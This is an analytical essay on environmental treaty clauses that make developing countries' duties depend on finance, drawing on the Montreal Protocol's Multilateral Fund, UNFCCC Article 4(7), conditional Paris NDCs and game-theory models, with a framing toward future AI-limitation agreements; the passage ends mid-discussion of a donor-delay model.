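# Environmental Treaty Duties That Depend on Finance: The Ozone and Climate Record and Its Lessons for AI Agreements

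## What a finance condition is and where it appears

Some environmental treaties ask developing countries to cut pollution and richer countries to help pay for the cuts. A few also make the developing countries' duty depend on that help. A finance condition is a clause or pledge that does this, whether the help is finance or technology. It may bring poor countries into a treaty, or it may excuse them from acting. Anyone who drafts an agreement to limit AI development and wants poorer states to sign it will face the same uncertainty.

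China's promise to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) illustrates the bargain. CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and they destroy the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet radiation. Developed countries had stopped making them by 1996, apart from small essential uses, and China then became the largest producer. In March 1999 an international committee, on which donors and recipients hold equal numbers of seats, approved a deal to pay China $150 million over ten years to cut its CFC production in stages and close all its plants. In November it approved a similar $82 million deal with India. Both sums appear in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999). According to Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000), the Indian money was compensation to CFC producers for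 losses from keeping to annual production ceilings.

On 1 July 2007 China shut five of its six remaining plants making ozone-depleting chemicals, two and a half years before the treaty deadline. This cut production to about 550 tonnes, from a peak of 55,000 tonnes in 1998, according to the World Bank's *China closes ozone depleting chemical plants* (2007). The one remaining plant made CFCs for asthma inhalers. The World Bank helped to run the programme, so its account is not independent. From 2013, monitoring stations detected rising concentrations of CFC-11, and more than half of the new emissions came from China, where the authorities then cracked down on illegal producers. Still, China had agreed to close a large industry, other countries had agreed to pay, and both sides did most of what they had promised.

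### What the three treaties require

The Chinese and Indian deals rest on the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty under which countries phase out ozone-depleting substances on fixed timetables. Both developed and developing countries have binding limits, but most developing countries are Article 5 parties, which qualify for later deadlines and funding. According to UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms per head each year of the main CFCs and halons (gases used in fire extinguishers) to qualify, either when the treaty took effect for it or at some point before 1999.

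The money comes from the Multilateral Fund, which governments set up in 1990 as part of a bargain struck in London. Developed countries pay into it on the United Nations scale of assessments, and it finances the phase-out in Article 5 parties. The Protocol's financial article, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 10*, requires the Fund to meet all "agreed incremental costs", which are the extra costs of complying with the treaty, in the amount the Fund accepts. In 2010, for instance, the Fund's Executive Committee set the extra running costs it would cover for makers of air conditioners at $6.30 for each kilogram of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs, the milder successors to CFCs) they gave up. Seven donor and seven recipient countries sit on that committee, and donors replenish the Fund every three years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (1999).

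The Protocol's finance condition, in Article 5(5), makes both the ability of Article 5 parties to meet their limits and their success in doing so depend on the promised finance and technology. When a country misses its limits, its case goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of member governments. The committee examines non-compliance and makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all members. Governments care who sits on the committee. In July 2026, according to UNEP, the parties faced a possible vote over one seat, which would have been their first failure to reach consensus in the Protocol's forty-year history.

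The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 requires developing countries to report their greenhouse gas emissions and draw up national programmes on climate change, but it does not limit their emissions. Even these light duties are subject to a finance condition. Under Article 4(7), how far developing countries carry them out depends on whether developed countries provide the finance and technology they promised. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding emissions targets to the convention, but only for developed countries.

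The Paris Agreement of 2015 ended that division. Every party must now submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate plan that it writes for itself and renews every five years. Many developing countries split their plans into an unconditional target, which the country says it will meet with its own means, and a conditional target, which it says it will meet only with international support. Indonesia, for example, promised to hold its 2030 emissions 29% below their expected path unaided and up to 41% below it with help. *Conditions (and risks) attached* (Pickering et al., Devpolicy, 2019), which gives this example, counted 136 NDCs that were wholly or partly conditional, out of 195 countries that had submitted one.

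In the Montreal Protocol and the climate convention, the finance condition is a clause of the treaty and is the same for every developing country. Under the Paris Agreement, each government writes its own, and the four researchers found that countries often did not define their conditions clearly. They also compared the cost of the conditional plans with the $100 billion a year that developed countries had pledged to mobilise from 2020. The whole sum would have paid for the fully conditional plans, but for only about 23% of the partly conditional ones.

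### Arrangements that resemble a finance condition

Article 5 parties got more time as well as money, but the two are separate. A later deadline only postpones a duty, and once the date arrives the country must comply whether or not anybody has paid. Even before the Multilateral Fund existed, the original text of Article 5 let qualifying countries delay compliance by ten years. For HCFCs, the present text requires Article 5 parties to freeze consumption in 2013, cut it by 10% in 2015 and by 35% in 2020, and end it in 2030, apart from small allowances for uses such as servicing old equipment. A government that wants to use lack of money as a defence against those dates has to rely on Article 5(5), not on the timetable.

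Aid without strings has no effect on what the recipient must do, and much climate aid is close to this. Pickering and his colleagues compared the countries that made their NDCs conditional on support with the countries that already received climate-related aid, and the two groups did not match well. In nearly every category of country, the share that received aid was larger than the share that had made their NDCs conditional on it. Donors were evidently paying for other reasons, and if they had stopped, many recipients would have had no conditional pledge to withdraw in response.

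A performance condition is the reverse of a finance condition, because payment depends on the recipient first doing something. It is the condition most often mistaken for a finance condition, since it involves the same parties and the same money. When the Multilateral Fund gave China $95 million in April 2013 to reduce its production of HCFCs, it did so "in exchange for verified annual reductions" (World Bank, *China Receives US$95 Million Grant to End Production of Ozone-Depleting Global-Warming Gases*, 2013).

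The Multilateral Fund's model contract, in UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010), sets conditions for releasing each instalment. At least sixty days before the meeting that is due to release the money, the country must show that it kept within its consumption limits in every relevant year and, unless the committee waives the requirement, that an independent body has verified this. It must also have used more than 20% of the previous instalment and have an approved plan for the next one. A country that misses a limit loses its claim to the scheduled money. The committee can restore the payments once the country has caught up, and it can deduct a fixed sum for each tonne of excess, weighted by how much damage the substance does to ozone. It applied a penalty clause of this kind to one country in April 2010. In 1999 the committee was already approving refrigerant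 management plans on the understanding that no money would go out until the country had laws in place to control imports.

The Montreal system therefore makes a country's treaty duty depend on funding, and makes the funding under each grant depend on the country's results. This complicates any lesson from China, because the closures might be due as much to the verification as to the promise of funds. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* (Zhao 2002) concludes that a fund should keep paying only while the recipient can show that it is meeting its treaty obligations.

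### Two claims about what the condition does

Supporters of finance conditions say that the conditions let poor countries accept duties they would otherwise have refused. This is the participation claim, where participation means joining a treaty and accepting its limits, not just signing it. They argue that a government that fears paying for a phase-out from its own budget will stay out of the treaty, or will sign and ignore the limits. If the treaty frees it from the duty when donors fail to pay, signing is much less risky.

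The excuse claim is that the same clause let governments put off action indefinitely. A standing excuse is a reason for inaction that is always available. A finance condition can provide one because a government can always call the promised finance inadequate, even when it could have acted. Donors rarely pay all they pledge. Between 1991 and 1998 they pledged $983 million to the Multilateral Fund and paid $858 million, or 87%, and UNEP recorded arrears for each of those years. Any Article 5 party could therefore have truthfully cited a shortfall at any time in that period.

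Both claims could be right, of different countries or even of the same country in different decades. They do call for different evidence.

The evidence for the participation claim is who joined and what limits they accepted. Membership alone is weak evidence, because a treaty that asks for little will attract nearly everyone. It is stronger evidence if countries joined soon after the money became available, or if hesitant governments gave the money as their reason. Zhao found that access to the Fund was a major impetus for China's ratification of the Protocol, which is evidence of this kind, though it concerns only one country, and a large one. The limits matter just as much. A binding ceiling that forces factories to close is stronger evidence than a duty to write reports, and a ceiling below what the country would have produced anyway is stronger evidence than one above it.

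A government that pleads lack of money supports the excuse claim if it had been paid, or if it would have gained by acting without payment. Checking whether it had been paid requires looking at the country's own grants, since the general state of the fund shows only that donors were behind. Whether it would have gained anyway depends on the costs of acting. Pickering and his colleagues suggest that most NDCs should have at least an unconditional core, which would include measures that cost nothing or save money. A government that puts such measures in its conditional target is asking others to pay for what it had reason to do anyway. The size of the gap between the conditional and unconditional targets is harder to interpret. Indonesia's extra 12 percentage points might reflect the real cost of the further cuts, or they might have been an opening bid.

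Parties can complain about funding without using it as an excuse to break their commitments. Ten Article 5 parties, including China and India, once issued a joint declaration of concern about the "critical financial situation" of the Multilateral Fund (reproduced in UNEP's *Annex V*). But China and India also signed the agreements to close their CFC plants. Recipients have good reason to press for a larger fund even while they comply, and they can do so with each three-year budget. The estimates under discussion in July 2026 for the 2027–2029 budget started at $1.2 billion.

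It also matters whether anyone has fixed the sum that counts as enough. Under the Fund's 2010 rules, a country that used up to 360 tonnes of HCFCs a year could get a set amount for its refrigeration repair trade, between $51,700 and $198,000 for the period to 2015. In return, it had to commit to the 2013 freeze and the 2015 cut "without further requests for funding". After that, it could hardly argue that the grant was too small. The conditional parts of NDCs mostly lack such a figure, and the NDC guidance that governments agreed in 2018 did not address conditions at all. *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement*, published in Climate Policy, urges countries that want support to publish more credible cost estimates and detailed investment plans.

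Often the record contains no plea of inadequate finance, and that absence alone doesn't show whether a finance condition worked. Article 5 lets a country give formal notice that it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the finance was inadequate. Nobody can then open non-compliance proceedings against that country until the next Meeting of the Parties has considered the notice. If no country ever sent a notice, the finance may have been sufficient. Donors may instead have paid because they knew a notice was possible, in which case the condition worked without anyone invoking it. Or governments that fell behind may have found it easier to ask for more time in private.

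A country's silence about missing finance is even harder to interpret under the Paris Agreement. A country that receives no support and misses its conditional target has broken no promise, so it has nothing to explain. Silence is equally weak evidence of whether finance led a country to take part, since governments seldom record what they would have done if the treaty had offered them no money. The lack of a complaint therefore has to be considered alongside other facts, above all how much the country had received by then and what happened to its production or emissions afterwards.

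## What the treaty texts make conditional

How far a government can use a lack of finance to excuse unmet treaty duties depends on the treaty's wording. The Montreal Protocol gives little room, because a country has to ask for relief and the relief soon ends. The climate convention contains almost the same words but sets out no procedure, and lawyers disagree about what the words mean.

### Asking for relief under the Montreal Protocol

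In UNEP's text of the Protocol, the finance condition is a single sentence in Article 5(5), under which both the capacity to comply and compliance itself "will depend upon" finance and technology. It applies only to the control measures, which limit how much of each group of chemicals a country may make and consume. It does not apply to the duty to report data, the restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty, or Article 5(2), which turns the qualifying threshold of 0.3 kilograms per head into a cap on consumption. A country therefore had to stay under that cap even if it received no money from the Multilateral Fund.

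As the parties brought new chemicals under the treaty, they extended the finance condition to cover them. The latest are hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced older gases in refrigerators and air conditioners but warm the climate. Most Article 5 parties must freeze their HFC consumption from 2024 and cut it by 80% by 2045. The parties agreed to these limits, and to the condition on them, in 2016, after seeing how the clause worked for a quarter of a century. If donors had thought the clause a serious loophole, they would probably have resisted extending it.

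Article 5(5) does not by itself release any party from a limit. A government that wants relief must formally notify the Protocol's secretariat by letter under Article 5(6), which it can do at any time, even before it misses a deadline. The secretariat sends the letter to every other party, including donors. The government has then admitted its failure to all of them and opened itself to questions about whether it did all it could. The next Meeting of the Parties must consider the case and decide on "appropriate action", a term the Protocol does not define. The action might be more money, more time or a refusal.

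Article 5(7) blocks non-compliance proceedings while the country waits for the Meeting of the Parties to decide, but the limits themselves stay in force. Since the parties meet every year, this protection lasts about a year at most unless the Meeting votes to extend it. Under Article 5(9), that vote follows the same rule as decisions about the Fund: the parties try for consensus, and if they fail, they need two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the Article 5 parties and a majority of the others. Developing countries outnumber developed countries, but they cannot extend one another's protection without the consent of most developed countries. On a plain reading, the protection ends with the Meeting if the vote fails.

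Duval (1999), in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, an article she wrote as a law student, reads these provisions as a way for a country to escape the penalties of non-compliance, but the text only postpones the proceedings. The measures that the parties listed in 1992 for non-compliance range from assistance and cautions to the suspension of rights and privileges under the treaty, which can include access to the Fund. A government in trouble might well prefer assistance to a public quarrel with its donors. One would have to check the Protocol's compliance records to learn whether any government ever sent the letter.

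Article 5(8) also required the parties to review the situation of the Article 5 parties by 1995, including whether the finance and technology had arrived, and allowed them to revise the timetable if they thought it necessary. Article 5(8 bis) contains the outcome. Article 5 parties kept their ten-year delay and could still count it from the schedule agreed in London in 1990, under which CFCs were to end in 2000. Developed countries had meanwhile brought their own date forward to 1996, but the date for Article 5 parties remained 2010, fourteen years after theirs.

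This was generous, but every Article 5 party got the same extra time and final date. Recipients disappointed by the Fund's performance in its first years could use the review to seek a later deadline for all of them. After that, a government could use the same grievance to keep its own deadline open only by sending the letter.

The parties took similar steps for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and stored crops. Article 5(1 bis) required them to decide by 1996 what limits would apply to developing countries, and they eventually set a freeze in 2002, a 20% cut in 2005 and an end to most uses in 2015. Duval, writing when no single substitute worked for all crops, expected developing countries to have trouble meeting those dates. She thought their best option was the letter under Article 5(6), because they could stay in the treaty and force the donors to discuss money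 and substitutes at the next meeting.

### The same words without the procedure

Article 4(7) of the climate convention also uses the words "will depend on", but applies them to "the extent to which" developing countries carry out their commitments. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it adds that this extent will take fully into account that economic and social development and the eradication of poverty are those countries' "first and overriding priorities".

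The condition is wider than the Protocol's because it covers all of a developing country's duties under the convention, including those that cost little. A government that relies on it does not have to notify anyone or show that it took all practicable steps. No body is assigned to rule on its claim, and no meeting has to vote on whether it can keep relying on the condition.

Article 20(4) of the Convention on Biological Diversity, also from 1992, is nearly identical to the climate convention's clause. Article 13(4) of the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts long-lasting poisons such as DDT, is also close, but it adds technical assistance to what developed countries must deliver. It also requires due consideration for human health and the environment when poverty is taken into account. Neither article provides for notice or suspension, or sets an expiry date. Governments had agreed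 the Montreal procedure in 1990, so they knew how to write one, and the negotiating history may explain why they left it out.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, did not interpret Article 4(7) in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, which the General Assembly had requested. Such opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts take them seriously. The opinion cites the article in brackets, in a list of provisions that put the duty to co-operate into practice. Haidy Ahmed, who worked on the case for Egypt, complains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Pays?* (2026) that the judges passed over the link between what developed countries pay and what developing countries can do. But the Court said it did not need to address every obligation in the climate treaties, so its silence does not count for or against any reading of the article.

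### Three readings of Article 4(7)

The choice of reading matters most when donors pay only part of what they promised. Suppose a poor country has a programme to capture methane from its landfills and receives only half of the promised money.

If Article 4(7) is a legal condition, the government may lawfully stop the programme until the rest arrives. Ahmed comes close to this view. She reads the article together with Article 3 of the Paris Agreement, in which governments recognised the need to support developing countries, and concludes that developed countries must provide finance effectively enough for recipients to comply. The best argument for treating the clause as a condition is that it ought to have some effect. Articles 4(3) to 4(5) already oblige developed countries to provide finance and technology, so it is hard to see what Article 4(7) adds if it gives recipients no relief when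 the money fails to come.

The wording of Article 4(7) counts against reading it as a strict condition. Article 4 mostly uses "shall" for duties, but Article 4(7) uses "will". Its phrase "the extent to which" also suggests a matter of degree, whereas a condition is either met or not. The drafters did write a strict condition in Article 12(5), which lets a developing country's first report wait until funds are available. The Court held that the duties in Article 4(1) to publish emissions inventories, draw up national programmes and report on them are legally binding, and it did not make them conditional on finance. That holding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a conditional duty is also binding once its condition is met.

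The bigger problem is that someone has to decide whether the finance was effective. If each government decides for itself, the clause gives it a permanent legal excuse. Ahmed objects that the Court did not define adequate finance, but this also weakens her own reading, because without a measure of adequacy nobody could check a country's claim that finance fell short. Even under the Montreal Protocol, which has a procedure for hearing such claims, a country's limits stay in force while it waits. It would be odd if a vaguer clause with no procedure suspended a country's duties.

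If Article 4(7) is only a statement of fact, the government still owes the whole methane programme, and the lack of money explains the failure without excusing it. The verb supports this reading, since "will depend" is how people make predictions. The parallel sentence in the Montreal Protocol also supports it, because one of the two things that depend on finance there is the development of capacity, which can only depend on money as a matter of cause and effect. Judge Xue also put the point causally in her separate opinion in the 2025 case, in a passage that Ahmed quotes. She wrote that without finance and technology from developed states, vulnerable countries "will not be able to deal with the dilemma" between adapting to climate change and escaping poverty.

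But governments usually put their observations in a treaty's preamble, and this one is in the article that lists commitments. Its ending on poverty is also hard to read as a prediction, because if carrying out the commitments "will take fully into account" a country's priorities, somebody has to weigh them. The Court held that similar phrases in the next two paragraphs of the convention leave governments some discretion but are still binding. Those phrases oblige parties to "give full consideration" to some countries' needs and "take full account" of others'. However, those paragraphs use "shall" rather than "will", so the comparison is only partial.

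If Article 4(7) is a guide to how much one can expect of a poor state, the government must build what the half payment will buy, add what it can reasonably afford, and answer for anything less. The phrase "the extent to which" fits this reading, as does the distinction the Court's opinion repeatedly draws between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. A state breaches an obligation of result if it does not achieve the result, but it meets an obligation of conduct if it uses all the means at its disposal, even if it fails. Foreign money adds to those means, so a well-funded government owes more effort than one without funds.

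The Court's remarks on fairness also support this reading. It treated "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all countries share responsibility for the problem but do not have the same obligations, as a guide to interpreting the climate treaties. It also held that equity applies within the law and cannot displace it. On that view, poverty and missing finance can affect how much a state must do but cannot cancel its duty.

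Reading the treaty to expect less of poorer countries does not help them with obligations of result. The Court put emissions inventories, national programmes and reports in that group, and a state that fails to produce them is in breach however hard it tried. A government whose inventory is late because the money was late is therefore still in breach, although developed countries promised in Article 4(3) to cover the agreed full cost of this kind of reporting. The reading also gives recipients no leverage, because donors lose nothing when less is expected of a poor country.

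On the text alone, the best of the three readings is that the clause is a guide to expectations. This reading keeps the duty in force, gives the clause some effect and accounts for the sentence about poverty. It also makes it much harder for a government to use a lack of money as a standing excuse, since the government would have to show what it did with the money it had. In practice, though, no official or committee under the convention can demand that account or overrule a government that behaves as if Article 4(7) were a legal condition.

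### Conditional targets under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement connects finance and action differently. Article 4(5) provides that developing countries shall receive support and recognises that more support will allow for "higher ambition in their actions". More money should therefore lead to stronger plans, but it does not follow that less money reduces what a country is obliged to do.

Governments considered a formal condition for the Paris Agreement but did not adopt one. In *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement*, a briefing written six months before the Paris conference, Rajamani (2015) described conditionality as a design option that would let countries take on particular commitments as and when assistance arrived. The negotiating text at the time also included unconditional commitments for some countries and conditional ones for others. The final agreement has no such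 category. It does not define a conditional target, list the countries that may set one, or provide a test for whether a condition has been met. Conditional targets exist because governments wrote them into their own plans and other governments accepted those plans.

Making a target conditional has little legal effect, because the target was never binding. *Interpreting the Paris Agreement in its Normative Environment* (Rajamani, 2024) explains that parties must submit NDCs but do not have to achieve their targets. They must explain each plan clearly and report on progress. Under Article 4(2), they must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the plan. A government could break these duties, and a conditional target leaves most of them unchanged.

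Indonesia's pledge shows where a finance condition might matter. If no foreign support comes, Indonesia still has to submit its next plan and reports, and pursue measures aimed at the 29% cut it promised to make unaided. Its duty to aim at 41% is less clear. The plan makes that target conditional on support, so the government could say it has no such objective to pursue until help arrives. The government alone would judge whether the help was enough. The donors never signed the plan, so they have not accepted its conditions and the plan cannot oblige them to pay.

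Rajamani describes an expectation that each new plan will go further than the last. A government that moved a target from the unconditional part of its plan to the conditional part would arguably fall short of that expectation. However, the agreement's compliance committee exists to help parties comply and cannot reject a plan.

Ahmed argues that Article 4(7) also governs duties under the Paris Agreement. She relies on the Court's finding that the climate treaties support one another and that the Paris Agreement makes the convention's general obligations more specific. But Article 4(7) refers to commitments "under the Convention", and the Paris Agreement is a separate treaty with its own parties. The Court also noted that, under the Paris Agreement, a state's status as developed or developing can change with its circumstances. So even if the clause does apply, a country that can rely on it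 today might have a weaker claim after twenty years of growth.

### Whether donors legally owe the money

A finance condition is more useful to recipients if donors have a legal duty to pay. Whether donors to the Multilateral Fund have such a duty has been disputed since the early 1990s. The United States argued that its contributions were not a legal obligation. At their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, the parties failed to adopt a list of situations that would count as non-compliance, largely because it included failure to pay into the Fund.

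Duval argues that the contributions are binding. Under Article 10(6), the Fund "shall be financed by contributions" from developed countries, while contributions from other parties "shall be encouraged". The second phrase would be pointless if developed countries' contributions were also voluntary. She adds that, in the text of a treaty, developed countries accepted the UN scale of assessments and gave the parties authority over the budget. In 1995, representatives of several governments said that countries that deliberately refused to pay should face the non-compliance procedure.

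The case against Duval is that Article 10(6) concerns the Fund as a whole and does not set a sum or a due date for any country. The parties set both in later decisions, which governments often regard as political. The 2025 opinion gives Duval some support, because the Court held that decisions of the climate treaties' governing bodies can bind members when the treaty so provides. In UNEP's text of Article 10, paragraph 7 requires the parties to decide each budget and each country's percentage of it. If the Court's reasoning applies to the Montreal Protocol, a country that voted for the budget and then withheld its share would struggle to call the payment voluntary. The parties have left the question open, and Duval doubted that developing countries would press it, since the Implementation Committee could only make recommendations.

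An Article 5 party can get relief without winning this argument. In its letter under Article 5(6), it has to show that the parties did not adequately implement the finance and technology articles, but not that any particular donor broke the law. The drafters thus allowed a shortfall to count as grounds for relief even when nobody was in breach.

The climate treaties create a firmer duty to pay but are vaguer about the amount. The Court held that Articles 4(3) to 4(5) of the convention legally oblige developed countries to provide assistance. In a passage Ahmed quotes, it also held that the word "shall" in Article 9 of the Paris Agreement makes the duty to provide finance legally binding, but it set no figure. Under the convention, whether a country's finance is adequate is judged case by case, as a matter of good faith. Under the Paris Agreement, according to Bansard, who leads the Earth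 Negotiations Bulletin's reporting team, finance must be enough to allow the agreement's objectives to be achieved. Factors such as donors' capacity and recipients' needs can indicate that level.

A government with a complaint would have to show that a particular donor had made too little effort, given its wealth and the needs of the recipients. Ahmed thinks the Court should have made the duty more concrete by using the estimates of need in UN and Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, which would have given recipients a benchmark. The Court did not discuss what happens to a recipient's own duties when a donor pays less than it should, and even a precise sum would not have settled that.

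### Remedies in general treaty law

Two of the general rules on broken treaties in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties might help a country that did not receive its money. Article 60 covers material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose. Duval argues that failure to pay into the Multilateral Fund qualifies, because recipients need the money to comply and several developing countries refused to join the Protocol until it had a way to transfer aid.

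The remedy is of little use for protecting the ozone layer, however. A country specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty only between itself and the country that did not pay. This works for a treaty on, say, landing rights, where each pair of countries exchanges favours. But a factory that makes CFCs damages the ozone above every country, so a government cannot break its promise to one donor by resuming production while keeping its promise to the others. To suspend the treaty towards everybody, the complaining country would need the unanimous agreement of every other party except the one in breach.

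Duval does not discuss another rule in Article 60, which allows any party to suspend its performance towards everyone if one country's breach radically changes the position of all the rest. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, since no state can safely disarm while another rearms. One donor's arrears hardly have this effect. A default by a donor that paid a large part of the budget might come closer, but other donors could still make up the difference.

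Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the change affects an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transforms what they still have to do. Duval thinks that a collapse in funding would meet both tests, but she leaves out another requirement, that the parties did not foresee the change. The parties to the Montreal Protocol plainly foresaw that finance might fall short, because they wrote Article 5(5) to 5(7) for that event. The parties to the climate convention did the same in Article 4(7). A finance condition therefore makes Article 62 harder to use. In a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice also reserved the plea for exceptional cases.

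Under either article, a government must also notify the other parties of its legal argument before it stops performing, and normally give them three months to object. In this respect, general treaty law is closer to the Montreal procedure than to Article 4(7).

A country could also withdraw. According to Duval, a party to the Montreal Protocol may give notice after four years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. In October 1994, when donors had paid $216 million of the $393 million they had pledged since 1991, India threatened to leave unless they honoured their commitments. Duval doubted that such threats were worth much. The remaining parties may not trade controlled substances with a country that has left, or buy products containing them from it. Nor can a country stay in and opt out of a single limit, because the Protocol does not allow reservations.

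She saw more promise in publicity and in voting together. Tightening the timetable for a chemical already under control needs the support of a majority of Article 5 parties, so developing countries can together block faster cuts until donors pay. This gives them influence over future limits, but existing limits still apply.

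## What game models and experiments predict

A treaty's wording determines when a government may cite a lack of money as an excuse. Whether the government benefits from doing so depends on what it would lose and gain through restraint, and on how likely the money is to arrive. Economists and political scientists study these choices with game models, in which each country picks the action that is best for it given what the others do. An example with invented numbers shows why the participation claim and the excuse claim can both be right about the same clause.

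### A worked example

Suppose a treaty requires a reluctant country to close a polluting industry. Closing it would cost the country 10 and bring benefits worth 4, such as cleaner air, so the country would not do it without aid. Donors promise 8 towards the cost, and the government thinks the money will arrive with probability p.

Under a firm duty, the country must close the industry whether or not donors pay. It loses 6 for certain and receives 8 with probability p, so its average gain is 8p − 6. It breaks even when p is 0.75, and a government that thinks payment is less likely than that should refuse to sign.

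Under a finance condition, the country has no duty to act until the money arrives. It gains 4 + 8 − 10 = 2 if the money arrives and neither gains nor loses if it doesn't. The average gain is 2p, which is never negative, so the government can sign however little it trusts the donors.

The condition therefore affects participation only when trust is low, and trust can change. If a government with these costs had judged donors by their payments to the Multilateral Fund, it would have refused a firm duty in October 1994, when donors had paid about 55% of their pledges. It would have accepted one a few years later, when they had paid 87%.

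Now suppose closing the industry brings a country 12 instead of 4. This willing country gains 2 by acting at once, without help. But donors often want to pay only for cuts that would not have happened otherwise, so suppose a country that has already acted forfeits the payment. If the government waits and the money comes, it gains 12 + 8 − 10 = 10. If the money does not come and the government never acts, it gains nothing. Waiting is worth 10p on average and acting is worth 2, so the government waits whenever p is above 0.2.

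| Chance of payment | Reluctant country, firm duty | Reluctant country, finance condition | Willing country, firm duty | Willing country, finance condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Refuses | Signs, acts 10% of the time | Acts | Acts at once |
| 0.5 | Refuses | Signs, acts 50% of the time | Acts | Waits, acts 50% of the time |
| 0.8 | Signs and acts | Signs, acts 80% of the time | Acts | Waits, acts 80% of the time |

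When the chance of payment, p, is between 0.2 and 0.75, only the willing countries act under a firm duty. Under a finance condition, all the countries wait for the money, and on average a share p of them act. The condition therefore produces more restraint when p is greater than the share of countries that are willing. With ten countries and an even chance of payment, the finance condition gets five to act on average, while the firm duty gets three if three are willing and seven if seven are willing.

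The details of the rules affect how likely payment must be before a willing country waits for it. If the country can still act a year after a fruitless wait, and values next year's gain at 90% of this year's, it waits whenever p exceeds about 0.02, though the world then loses only a year of restraint. A duty to explain itself makes a country less likely to wait. If the government would give up 3 to avoid sending the letter that the Montreal Protocol requires, and would not act later if unpaid, it waits only when p exceeds about 0.38. Donors could also agree to pay for action already taken. Acting at once would then be worth 2 + 8p, which is more than 10p unless payment is certain, so nobody would wait. However, donors would pay 8 for cuts they could have had for nothing.

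Donors could avoid that expense if they knew which countries were willing, but a willing country has good reason to look reluctant. A fund that covers only the net cost of compliance would pay the reluctant country 6 and the willing country nothing. If the fund cannot tell how much each country benefits from closing the industry, the willing government gains by reporting a benefit of 4 instead of its true benefit of 12.

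### When side payments win members

The example takes the donors as given. Most models of environmental treaties start with the question of why any country would pay or cut emissions when it could leave that to others. In these models, an agreement is stable, or self-enforcing, if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given what every other country has chosen. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) applies this test to a two-stage game in which countries first decide whether to join, then set their emissions and any payments among members.

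Without payments, stable agreements among identical countries are very small. In an example with ten countries, each unit of pollution that anyone cuts brings every country a benefit of 1, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country on its own cuts 1 unit, because the next would cost it more than it gains. A group of k members counts the benefit to all of them, so each member cuts k units. In a group of three, each cuts 3. If one leaves, it cuts only 1 and the remaining two cut 2 each. The leaver loses 4 in benefits and saves 4 in costs, so it has no reason to leave. A country that leaves a group of four loses 6 and saves 7.5, so a group of four is unstable. The symmetric version of Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge's model has the same limit of three members.

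With ten countries, three members could easily pay a fourth to join. The fourth would lose 1.5 by joining, while each of the original three would gain 2.5. But once the fourth has joined, each of the three does better to leave and enjoy the others' cuts. It would have 15.5 outside, compared with 13.5 as a member after paying its share of the compensation. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) show more generally, in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, that members can finance payments that enlarge the group, even to include every country, but only if some countries commit themselves to co-operating.

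The economist Scott Barrett found in 2001 that strong differences between countries can substitute for commitment. His model, as Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge describe it, has two types of country, and each country either pollutes or abates. If the types differ enough, some countries would never join an agreement without payments, so the others know they have to pay them.

In Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge's model, countries can choose any level of emissions, and the effect of payments depends on how the countries differ. If some suffer much more from pollution than others, they have more to spend on other countries' cuts, and the size of the stable agreement grows with the gap. Only one or two badly affected countries make the payments. If countries differ only in the cost of cutting pollution, payments attract few members, because each new low-cost member makes leaving more tempting for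 the other low-cost members and the money available does not rise enough to offset this. This is a problem for climate finance, which is often justified on the grounds that cuts are cheaper in poorer countries.

Whether an agreement holds together also depends on how its members share the gains. *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, a London School of Economics working paper, showed in a numerical exercise that a better-designed sharing formula can hold an agreement together where several standard ones fail. A formula has to give each member at least as much as it would get by leaving. No formula could do that in the group of four above, because the members have 56 between them and would need 62.

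The prospect of payment can also shrink an agreement. Hoel and Schneider (1997) modelled countries that differ only in a non-environmental cost, which represents social norms and depends on how many countries have signed. Unless every country would have signed without payments, the largest stable agreement is smaller when payments are available, because a country that hopes for money has less reason to join without it. This resembles the willing country's wait to act, except that here the country waits to sign. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, who discuss this model, reply that the result depends critically on how Hoel and Schneider specified the social cost.

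These models provide evidence that money can attract members, but little evidence about finance conditions themselves. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge analyse a game in which every country that signs complies in full and payments within the group always arrive. This corresponds to p = 1 in the worked example, where a reluctant country would accept a firm duty. The case for a finance condition depends on the chance that donors will not pay, which these models leave out.

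### Why a donor may wait

*The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) examines why donors delay. In its model, an owner can cut down a forest that a buyer wants to keep standing. Each period the buyer decides whether to buy the forest, and if he declines, the owner decides whether to cut it. The game ends when the forest is sold or cut. Unlike an ordinary customer, the buyer benefits from the forest for as long as it stands, whether or not he has paid.

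Neither the buyer nor the forest's owner can settle on a fixed plan. If the buyer were sure to buy soon, the owner would keep the forest standing to sell it, so the buyer could put off paying. If the owner were sure to cut, the buyer would hurry to buy, so the owner would do better to wait. In the only stable outcome that does not change from period to period, the buyer buys and the owner cuts with probabilities just high enough to leave the other side indifferent between acting and waiting.

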